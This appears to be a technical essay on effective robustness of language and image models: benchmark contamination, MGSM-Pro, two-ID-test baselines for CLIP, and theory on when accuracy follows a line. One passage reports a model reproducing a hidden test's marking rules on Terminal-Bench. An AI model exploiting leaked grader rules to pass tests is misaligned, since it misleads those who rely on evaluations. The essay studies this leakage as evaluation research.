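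Other studies change only the wording of existing questions, which is closer to an artificial edit than to a natural shift. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions for 34 models. Accuracy changed, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same, as it would if they followed a common trend. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing errors lowered accuracy about as much in commercial models as in open ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell the most, though the researchers had set it to do as little reasoning as possible.

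Evidence is mixed on whether model size affects sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no significant relation between size and sensitivity to the form of the prompt on any of five benchmarks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models and found that replacing words in MMLU questions lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average. Larger models tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop, which the study interprets as lower robustness on this test.

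That doesn't follow from the gaps alone, because a weak model's score can't fall far before it reaches chance. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Suppose rewording makes every model guess on 15 percent of the questions it can answer without guessing. A model that scores 85 percent can answer 80 percent of the questions and guesses on the rest, so its score falls by 9 points. The score of a model that starts at 30 percent falls by less than one point.

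### MGSM-Pro: 18 models in nine languages

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) turned 248 problems from MGSM, a multilingual test derived from GSM8K, into templates and filled in new names, new numbers or both. Some versions also contain an irrelevant sentence. Native speakers checked the translations. The languages were English, Chinese, French and Japanese, which have a lot of text online, and Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, which have much less. Each model answered five altered versions of every problem.

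Changing only the names made little difference to scores. Changing the numbers lowered scores considerably, and adding an irrelevant sentence as well lowered them the most. Xu and colleagues report only the drops in score, and they find no consistent relation between the drop and model size. On average, the Gemma 3 models lost about 17 points at every size from 4 to 27 billion parameters, while the larger GPT-OSS model lost 8.7 points and the smaller one lost 14.7. They also conclude that more recent, more capable models are more robust.

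Their published averages can be checked against a trend. Across the 18 models, scores on the versions with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence correlate with the original scores at about 0.97. A line fitted to all 18 models on logit scales has a slope of 1.11 and an intercept of −0.81. The table shows 12 of the models.

| Model | Original | Altered | Predicted | Distance from the line |
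|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 84.1 | 83.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 89.2 | 82.3 | 82.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 70.1 | 75.8 | −5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 74.2 | 73.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 63.2 | 66.5 | −3.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 70.4 | 65.9 | +4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6 | 54.6 | 55.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.0 | 52.3 | 49.2 | +3.1 |
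| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0 | 34.4 | 43.2 | −8.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.9 | 51.2 | 39.7 | +11.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9 | 32.1 | 29.7 | +2.4 |

The two Gemini 3.0 models have the smallest drops, about 6 to 7 points, but they lie almost exactly on the line, so their drops are about what their high accuracy on the known benchmarks predicts. Relative to the line, newer models do tend to be higher than older ones from the same developer, by 6 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash over Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7 for GPT-5 over GPT-4.1 and 8 for Gemma 3 27B over Gemma 2 27B.

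Part of this may come from the reasoning settings. Xu and colleagues switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, but GPT-5, the two Gemini 3.0 models and the two GPT-OSS models didn't allow it, so these ran at their lowest reasoning setting. All five are on or above the line. A little extra reasoning would help more with unfamiliar numbers than with an easy or remembered problem.

Qwen 3 32B's large positive distance from the line comes mostly from averaging over languages. The model scored about 89 percent in the four high-resource languages and 5.6 percent in Twi, where it could lose at most 5.6 points. An average of very high and very low scores behaves differently from a single score in the middle, but comparing it with the line treats the two as the same.

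The drops also don't prove that models had memorised the original problems. The templates guarantee valid answers, but the new numbers can still be harder to calculate with. If they are, a model with weak arithmetic would fall below the line without having seen any test question. In English with only the numbers changed, arithmetic errors affected 14.8 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 4.0 percent of DeepSeek V3's. Zhang and colleagues guarded against harder numbers in GSM1k by matching the sizes of the answers.

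### How much leaked questions raise scores

Searches of training text find many benchmark questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7 percent of MMLU's questions and about a third of ARC's overlap with DCLM-baseline, a large web corpus. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports contamination in 13.8 percent of 513 sampled MMLU questions, and estimates that it raises accuracy by 3 to 5 points depending on the category. In the same study, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 points when 100 questions were reworded to refer to their subjects indirectly. The drops were largest in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, where the search had also found high contamination. Indirect wording also makes questions harder, so contamination can't explain the whole 7-point drop.

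*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has more direct evidence. It gave four pretrained models a benchmark question and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then produced other questions from the same test, with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, in one case copying a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent.

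The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

This adjustment overstates the inflation, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.7 percent, which means it solved all six problems it didn't reproduce. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it answered about 92 percent of the reproduced questions correctly and about 86 percent of the others. This 6-point difference is a more plausible measure of what memorising added, though ERNIE may also have trained on the questions it didn't reproduce.

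A test's marking rules can also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined how Kimi-K3.1-Pro worked on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests check what an agent does on a computer. One task was to produce a harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions didn't specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in its work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. A newer model can therefore be further below the line than its predecessor because of its training data, even if it is better at new tasks.

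### Why scores near 100 percent are hard to use

Many current models score close to 100 percent on older benchmarks, and at that level the logit scale turns tiny differences in the ID score into large differences in the prediction. In English, Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly answered 243 of 248 original MGSM problems (98.0 percent), and GPT-4.1 answered 239 (96.4 percent).

Suppose the baseline has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1:

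| Correct answers out of 248 | ID accuracy | Logit | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 | 98.0 | 3.88 | 94.7 |
| 239 | 96.4 | 3.28 | 90.7 |
| 124 | 50.0 | 0 | 26.9 |
| 120 | 48.4 | −0.06 | 25.6 |

A difference of four correct answers changes the prediction by 4 points near the top of the scale and by 1.3 points in the middle. Because of sampling error, a score of 243 out of 248 has a 95 percent interval of about 95.4 to 99.1 percent, which corresponds to predictions from 88 to 98 percent. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 93.2 percent on the English questions with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, so its effective robustness under this invented baseline could be from about +5 to −5 points. A few wrong reference answers in the test would shift the prediction just as much.

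Saturation also squeezes models together on the ID axis. In the four high-resource languages, the original scores of ten models that Xu and colleagues report in detail lie within 4 points of each other, while their altered scores are spread over 19 points:

| Model | Original, four languages | Altered, four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.5 | 75.9 |
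| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 91.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.5 | 85.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.1 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 93.2 | 89.6 |

The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.7, so a line fitted to them would be a poor baseline. Direct comparisons between models with equal ID scores still work. Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B are similar in size and almost tied on the original problems, but Qwen scores 14 points higher on the altered ones. The choice of scale or baseline can't explain that difference, but better arithmetic or less exposure to the original problems could.

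## Whether the zero-shot advantage depends on which test set counts as in-distribution

A model that has memorised a public benchmark gets an inflated ID score, which makes it look fragile. The opposite error can occur when a model has not been trained on the ID dataset. Such a model tends to score lower there than a model trained on it, so the baseline predicts a lower OOD score and the model looks robust. Shi and colleagues raised this objection about image models in 2023, and it applies equally to the zero-shot and in-context models that were well above the trend in the 350-model survey.

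### How the choice of axis can reverse a result

Suppose one model is trained on dataset A and another on dataset B, and each does better on held-out examples from its own dataset.

| Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | OOD accuracy | Effective robustness, A as ID test | Effective robustness, B as ID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 80 | 70 | 64.9 | 0 | +13.0 |
| Trained on B | 70 | 80 | 64.9 | +13.0 | 0 |

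In each case, the baseline is the line for models trained on the ID dataset, which has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.77 on the logit scale. The two models are equally accurate out of distribution, yet the one not trained on the ID dataset always seems 13 points more robust.

Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet as the ID test, the line for the YFCC models was higher, except at very low accuracies.

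YFCC has no class labels, so the researchers made a second ID test by searching the images' tags for ImageNet class names. They held out 50 images for each of 451 classes. With this as the ID test, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

The advantage doesn't always reverse. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the YFCC models had higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, and about the same when YFCC was.

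### Predicting OOD accuracy from two ID scores

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both ID tests at once. The baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID tests, and least squares gives the weights w_x and w_y and the intercept b. Effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted OOD accuracy.

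In the invented example, a plane with both weights at 0.5 and an intercept of −0.5 predicts an out-of-distribution accuracy of 64.9 percent for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two scores. The researchers trained some models on random subsets of a single dataset, ranging from 5 to 50 percent, and others on mixtures of the two datasets. The models trained on mixtures have scores between those of models trained on either dataset alone, which helps test whether a single plane describes them all.

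They first compared models trained on CIFAR-10 with models trained on ImageNet, using rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 as OOD tests. They then compared ImageNet models with zero-shot CLIP models trained on YFCC or on LAION, a much larger collection of captioned images from the web. The averages below cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings).

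| Models | OOD test | Effective robustness, one ID test | Effective robustness, two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models | CIFAR-10.2 | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| ImageNet models | CINIC-10 | +2.77 | −0.52 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, YFCC-15M | Average of four | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, LAION-15M | Average of four | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Zero-shot OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | Average of four | +22.59 | +1.30 |

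The single ID test is CIFAR-10 in the first two rows and ImageNet in the others. Adding the second ID test raised R² from 0.981 to 0.996 on CIFAR-10.2. It raised R² much more in the comparison with LAION models, from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch.

A higher R² is weak evidence by itself, because adding a predictor cannot lower R² on the data used for the fit. The researchers also fitted the line and the plane to all the groups together, which pulls each group's average towards zero. The OpenCLIP result avoids both problems, because those models were not used in the fit. Their average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. One sizeable gain remained, of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

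Some fine-tuned CLIP models also kept part of their advantage. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LAION models on ImageNet, then averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as Wortsman and colleagues had proposed. The averaged models had an effective robustness of 8.3 points with one ID test. With two, they had 4.7 points, compared with 2.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because an averaged model's training distribution is unclear.

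They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard image classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* attributes CLIP's large robustness gains to its more diverse training images. In that study, CLIP models trained on 463,622 ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr captions stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Both studies therefore trace CLIP's position above the ImageNet line to its training data, but they disagree about whether to call that position robustness.

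### How much of CLIP's advantage is familiarity

Adding a second ID test can also remove too much of the measured advantage. If LAION contains many drawings and paintings, a test set sampled from it will contain some too, and accuracy on that test set will partly measure accuracy on renditions. The plane would then predict ImageNet-Sketch scores well because one of its inputs already includes sketches. An effective robustness of zero would mean only that a model does as well on sketches as expected from its training on sketches. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual OOD tests may be less out of distribution for models with very large training sets.

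Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP's scores are explained by test images that resemble its training images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch test images in LAION, and of 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35 percent of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69 percent of the duplicated ones.

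They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest ImageNet training image, and trained CLIP again. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent, but the ImageNet line predicts only about 14 percent for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. About 30 points of effective robustness remained, so near-copies of the test images can't be its main cause.

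However, many less similar sketches remained in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure could delete other sketches of dogs but leave sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from common test sets by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used the labels to build automatic classifiers.

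The researchers cautiously estimate that renditions made up at least 7.9 percent of a deduplicated version of LAION, compared with 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training set. Even in a version of LAION with the nearest neighbours of six test sets removed, at least 6.4 percent of the images, or about 12 million, were renditions. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when the researchers trained it only on 57 million natural images. They conclude that examples from the test domain explain a significant part of CLIP's performance.

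The two experiments are compatible. CLIP doesn't need close copies of the test sketches in its training data, but it benefits from training on other sketches. Its advantage over ImageNet models is therefore partly familiarity with the style. When ImageNet is the only in-distribution test set, the whole advantage appears as effective robustness.

### The same reversal in language-model losses

Nobody seems to have analyzed language models with several ID tests, and Shi and colleagues leave language to future work. The losses that Mayilvahanan and colleagues published in *LLMs on the Line* allow a small check of whether the choice of ID test also matters for text. The table shows four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters. Lower losses are better, and FineWeb-Edu is the OOD test because none of the four models trained on it.

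| Pretraining corpus | Architecture | Loss on C4 | Loss on The Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.05 | 3.29 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.71 | 2.75 | 3.32 |

All four models have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, the out-of-distribution test. When C4 is the in-distribution test, the models trained on The Pile look more robust because they have a much higher loss on C4 but do about as well on FineWeb-Edu. When The Pile is the in-distribution test, the models trained on C4 look more robust for the same reason.

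Using both losses removes the conflict. The same publication lists four slightly smaller C4 and Pile models. Across all eight, neither loss on C4 nor loss on The Pile explains more than a fifth of the variation in FineWeb-Edu loss by itself. A plane that combines them explains at least 98 percent:

FineWeb-Edu loss ≈ 0.73 · C4 loss + 0.27 · Pile loss − 0.12

This is only an illustration, since the eight models form two tight clusters and the plane has three fitted parameters. It also uses raw loss instead of accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the corpus moves the curve doesn't depend on the choice of axis, but a claim that one corpus makes models more robust than another could depend on it.

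### Zero-shot models on a SQuAD axis

The 350-model survey used only SQuAD as its ID test. Its prompted models had little or no training on SQuAD, so they are much like the invented model trained on B when A is the ID test.

The objection also fits the decline in effective robustness that Awadalla and colleagues saw as GPT models trained on more SQuAD examples. Part of each gain on SQuAD may have come from learning its annotators' habits.

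The comparison with CLIP is inexact, though, because the ImageNet classifiers had never trained on YFCC or LAION, whereas the fine-tuned language models had pretraining similar to that of the prompted ones. On an ID test made from pretraining text, the two groups of language models might score about the same, and then neither would look more robust.

The objection also can't easily explain Si and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and RoBERTa. GPT-3 scored only 2 points lower than RoBERTa on the ID datasets and 15 points higher on the OOD ones, so an ID score that was too low can explain little of its lead. GPT-3 may still have seen more text like that in the OOD datasets, and a second ID test could reveal this.

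Awadalla and colleagues released all their evaluations, so a partial check would need no new models. Researchers could put NewsQA on the horizontal axis instead of SQuAD, since neither the fine-tuned nor the prompted models had trained on its questions for this task. If the prompted models' advantage disappeared, training on SQuAD would be the likely cause of the advantage. If the advantage remained, the objection would be much weaker, though some models' pretraining data may have included more news than others'.

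### What a two-test version would need

A full version of Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what data every model was trained on. That rules out most commercial models, but GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on The Pile, which is public. Researchers could hold out passages from The Pile, pretrain new models on the rest, and have crowdworkers write questions about the held-out passages using the SQuAD procedure. F1 on these questions would be the second in-distribution score.

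The study would also need models with many combinations of the two scores, obtained by varying the amounts of pretraining and SQuAD training. Shi and colleagues were able to train dozens of image models, but doing the same with language models large enough to answer questions zero-shot would cost far more. Each additional corpus would require another ID test and more models.

Deciding what such a test should contain is even harder. *LMD3* (2024) uses the simplest definition, in which text taken directly from the training corpus is ID and everything else is OOD. This works for studying how a model handles text it has seen, but not for measuring ID accuracy, which should come from held-out examples. Under this definition, every newly written question is OOD, even one about a Wikipedia passage in the corpus.

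A random sample of held-out passages would contain some of the same kinds of text as the OOD tests, because a corpus such as The Pile includes web pages, medical articles and books. Shi and colleagues assume that the two ID tests are closer to each other than to the OOD tests, which may not be true of SQuAD and a random sample of The Pile. Sorting the corpus by source could help, but deciding what counts as a review or a news story across a pretraining corpus is probably no easier than deciding what counts as a sketch.

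*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes how to evaluate strong pretrained models reasonably as a fundamental open problem. A drop in accuracy may reflect how far the test data is from the pretraining and fine-tuning data combined, rather than from the fine-tuning data alone. Training models from scratch would be cleaner but would take a lot of compute. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this on a small scale, training a model on simple stories that should contain no typing errors and then adding errors to a chosen share of the words, so that the shift is new to the model and adjustable.

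Familiarity could also be a matter of degree. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures how closely the word frequencies of a pretraining corpus match those of a benchmark. It reports that this measure tracks zero-shot accuracy on 12 benchmarks for models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters, pretrained on four corpora. A study of effective robustness could use such a measure in the baseline instead of a second ID test. But word frequencies leave out a lot, including whether the corpus contains questions with answers.

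Whether a test is ID for a language model depends on its form as well as its text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a language model's evaluation distribution to include prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. An ID test for a prompted model would therefore have to match the form of the questions used in its training, which developers seldom disclose.

### The practical claim and the causal claim

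Someone who needs answers about Reddit posts, product reviews and news articles may not care why a model does well on all of them. A model above the SQuAD trend scores higher on those sources than the trend predicts for a fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score. Using a different ID test doesn't change either model's OOD score. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* describes the practical goal as consistent performance. A model with 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet should ideally also reach 75 percent on ImageNetV2, since people can. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points, while CLIP lost about 6.

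This is a good reason to keep reporting distance from the SQuAD trend, but how much that distance matters to a user depends on which models they are choosing between. The survey's best fine-tuned and best in-context models did equally well out of distribution, so a user choosing between them gains nothing from the in-context model's steadier scores.

The claim that pretraining confers robustness needs more evidence, because several causes can put a prompted model above the trend. The model may not have learned the SQuAD-specific patterns that raise a fine-tuned model's ID score. Its pretraining data may contain a lot of text similar to the OOD tests. Or pretraining may have produced reading comprehension that generalizes to unfamiliar sources, as the strong form of the causal claim requires.

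The cause matters to users once a model has to work on text that no test set covers, such as a company's internal records. An advantage that comes from pretraining on many product reviews would probably not extend to those records, whereas a general reading skill might. In the nearest evidence from language, Longpre and colleagues found that biomedical scores dropped after they removed medical articles from the pretraining corpus, which suggests that coverage matters.

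A more direct test, modeled on the CLIP experiments, would be to remove all product reviews from a corpus, pretrain a model on the rest, and test it on SQuAD and the Amazon questions, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on SQuAD. If zero-shot prompting kept its advantage on Amazon after adjusting for SQuAD scores, familiarity with reviews couldn't explain it. Repeating the comparison with NewsQA as the in-distribution test would show how much of the advantage came from using SQuAD in that role.

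## What theory says about when the line holds

Effective robustness presupposes that ordinary models follow a line, and nothing guarantees that they will. Older theory connects the two scores only through an inequality:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here D and D′ are the sources of the ID and OOD data, and d measures how different they are. If d is 0.2, a model with 90 percent ID accuracy could have OOD accuracy anywhere from 70 to 100 percent. For text the inequality rules out very little, because common versions of d depend on how easily a classifier can tell the two sources apart, and Amazon reviews are easy to tell from Wikipedia articles. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) makes the same objection with a toy case where flipping a single pixel between training and test makes the bound useless.

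*From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that low error on one distribution implies low error on another only under some assumption about how the two are related. A theory of the line therefore has to explain which relations produce it.

### A case where every classifier lies on one line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al.) works out when the line holds for a very simple kind of data. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 equally often. The list x equals the class average, yμ, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each number. A linear classifier has a weight for each number and predicts the sign of the weighted sum, w·x.

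To find the classifier's accuracy, multiply w·x by the true label. The product is positive exactly when the prediction is right, and it has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Therefore

ID accuracy = Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose the shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ. The same classifier has

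OOD accuracy = Φ(α w·μ / (γσ‖w‖))

and taking the probit of both accuracies gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

The slope α/γ doesn't depend on w, so all linear classifiers lie on the same line, whatever method produced them. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1 percent ID accuracy has 75.8 percent OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7 percent ID accuracy has 91.9 percent OOD accuracy. This line always passes through 50 percent on both tests. Lines fitted to real data usually also need an intercept, which the simple case doesn't explain.

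The full theorem also lets the class averages move in a new direction:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here Δ is a random direction and β is the distance moved. The shift adds a term β w·Δ to the numerator of the OOD formula. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is usually tiny. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β / (γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

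Suppose β is 0.5, γ and σ are 1, and δ is 0.05. With 10 dimensions, the right-hand side is 0.43, so a classifier with an expected OOD accuracy of 75.8 percent could score from 61 to 87 percent. With 100,000 dimensions, its accuracy could differ from 75.8 percent by only about a tenth of a point. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of the 100,000-dimension case, nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours also followed the line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

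The theorem requires the classifier to be independent of Δ, and pretraining can break this condition. If the pretraining data contain information about the direction of Δ, w may point partly along it. If w is at 60 degrees to Δ and the other numbers are the same as before, the extra term adds 0.25 on the probit scale and raises expected OOD accuracy from 75.8 to 82.9 percent. The model then has 7 points of effective robustness because its pretraining covered the shift. A language model pretrained on many product reviews before SQuAD training could gain accuracy on the Amazon questions in the same way.

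Whether the line holds also depends on how the shift spreads noise across features. If one feature has a mean of 1 and noise with standard deviation 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1, a classifier that uses either feature alone scores 84.1 percent. If the shift adds further noise with standard deviation 1 to both, accuracy falls to 76.0 percent with the large feature and 54.0 percent with the small one, so the two classifiers no longer fall on the same line. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, improves effective robustness in this setting, presumably because a classifier needs large weights to use small features.

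Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction to the test images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93. This is fairly good evidence that the theory applies at least partly to real images, though the shift was artificial.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* offers an explanation of the line that doesn't require normally distributed data. It assumes that each example is about as likely to occur in one test distribution as in the other, and that a weaker model rarely gets an example right when a stronger model gets it wrong. A stronger model then improves on a weaker one by getting additional examples right, which raises accuracy by about the same amount on both tests. The second assumption fails for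 some pretrained models. Andreassen and colleagues found that a pretrained image model at its peak effective robustness was often right on examples that more accurate models got wrong, so under this explanation we would expect it to depart from the line.

### Where Miller and colleagues found no line

The line failed most clearly on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of breast-cancer tissue. Models predict whether an image contains tumour tissue, and the OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95 percent ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent. Neither averaging over ten training runs nor ImageNet pretraining removed this spread, but strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced it.

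One possible cause is that many images come from the same slide or hospital and resemble each other, so the test set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-copies of a few images increased the OOD variation much more than doing the same to the training set. Question-answering test sets may have a mild version of this problem, because workers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph.

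On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed their line fairly closely (R² = 0.88), but models trained from scratch followed theirs only loosely (R² = 0.54). A version of the dataset with a different train-test split also lacked a regular trend.

Deliberately making a model worse is also an easy way to move it off the line. The classifier above has 97.7 percent ID and 91.9 percent OOD accuracy. Replacing half its answers with coin flips lowers these to 73.9 and 71.0 percent. The line predicts 67.3 percent OOD at that ID accuracy, so the coin flips produce almost 4 points of effective robustness.

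Miller and colleagues therefore restrict their conjecture to particular shifts, such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its rebuilt test set. They expect models trained to minimise average error on the ID data alone to have OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the probit line. The conjecture does not cover pretrained models.

### How a shortcut breaks the line

For example, say there are two features, with μ = (1, 1) and σ = 1, so both are equally useful in distribution. The first works the same way everywhere, but the second is a shortcut whose meaning reverses out of distribution, so μ′ = (1, −1).

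| Weights (reliable feature, shortcut) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 91.0 | 67.3 |
| (1, 1) | 92.1 | 50.0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 91.0 | 32.7 |
| (0, 1) | 84.1 | 15.9 |

The classifier that uses only the reliable feature and the one that uses only the shortcut have equal ID accuracy, but their out-of-distribution accuracy differs by 68.2 points, entirely because the second relies on the shortcut.

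These classifiers lie on a circle when plotted on probit axes, so no line can describe them. The ID probit is w·μ/‖w‖ and the OOD probit is w·μ′/‖w‖, and their squares always add up to 2. From the first row of the table to the third, ID accuracy rises by 8 points and OOD accuracy falls by 34. Equal weights give the highest possible ID accuracy, so ordinary training would lead towards a classifier that does no better than guessing on the OOD data.

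Language models can learn shortcuts of this kind. The post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to separate code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. When given English code and Spanish prose, the model classified them by language. A test set of new Spanish code and English prose would not have revealed this, even if its subject matter were very different from that of the training data.

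### Why a model on the line may still use shortcuts

Natural shifts rarely reverse a shortcut so completely. In the next table, only the shortcut's strength in the OOD data varies, meaning how strongly it indicates the right class. A strength of 1 matches training, and −1 reverses the shortcut.

| Shortcut strength, OOD | Reliable feature only | Shortcut only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
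| 0.5 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 85.6 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 76.0 |
| −1 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 50.0 |

At a strength of 0.5, the shortcut is much less useful than in training, but the classifier that uses both features is still the best of the three. It does worse than the classifier that uses only the reliable feature once the shortcut's strength falls below about 0.41. If the shift weakens both features by the same proportion, every classifier stays on one line, including the one that uses only the shortcut.

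Something like this may happen with SquadShifts, where questions resemble the answer sentences about as closely as in SQuAD. A model that finds answers by matching a question's wording to a sentence could still do so on the Reddit and Amazon questions. The line on these test sets is therefore weak evidence that models understand what they read. When a test removes such a cue, scores can be low, as they are on HANS.

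*OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) separates two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test data contain features that the training data lack, such as a new style of image. In a correlation shift, the features stay the same but their relation to the labels changes. The standard example of a correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which each colour predicts one label in training and the other in the test. Moving from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews is mostly a diversity shift.

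The same models can perform differently under shifts that preserve the correlation between objects and backgrounds and shifts that break it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested adversarially trained image networks on both. ImageNet-C blurs or otherwise corrupts ImageNet pictures, which affects objects and backgrounds alike and leaves their correlation intact. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was roughly constant across models. ObjectNet breaks such correlations, and the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Testing only on ImageNet-C would have missed their greater reliance on misleading features.

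### Inverse relations in real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten copies of one network that differed only in their random seed. They froze all but the last layer of each copy and retrained that layer for 1 to 10 passes over the data, using ten further seeds, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

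They also trained about 24,000 classifiers in groups of 24, adding a penalty when members of a group relied on the same features:

L = L_classification + λ · L_diversity

L_diversity sums how similarly the classifiers respond to small changes in the input, and λ was 10. The penalty leads to classifiers that ordinary training would rarely produce.

Within almost every copy of the network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The diverse classifiers covered a wider range of ID scores and made the decline obvious. Among them, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the classifier with the best OOD score did not have the best ID score. This is worse than the loss of effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues saw, because here OOD accuracy itself fell.

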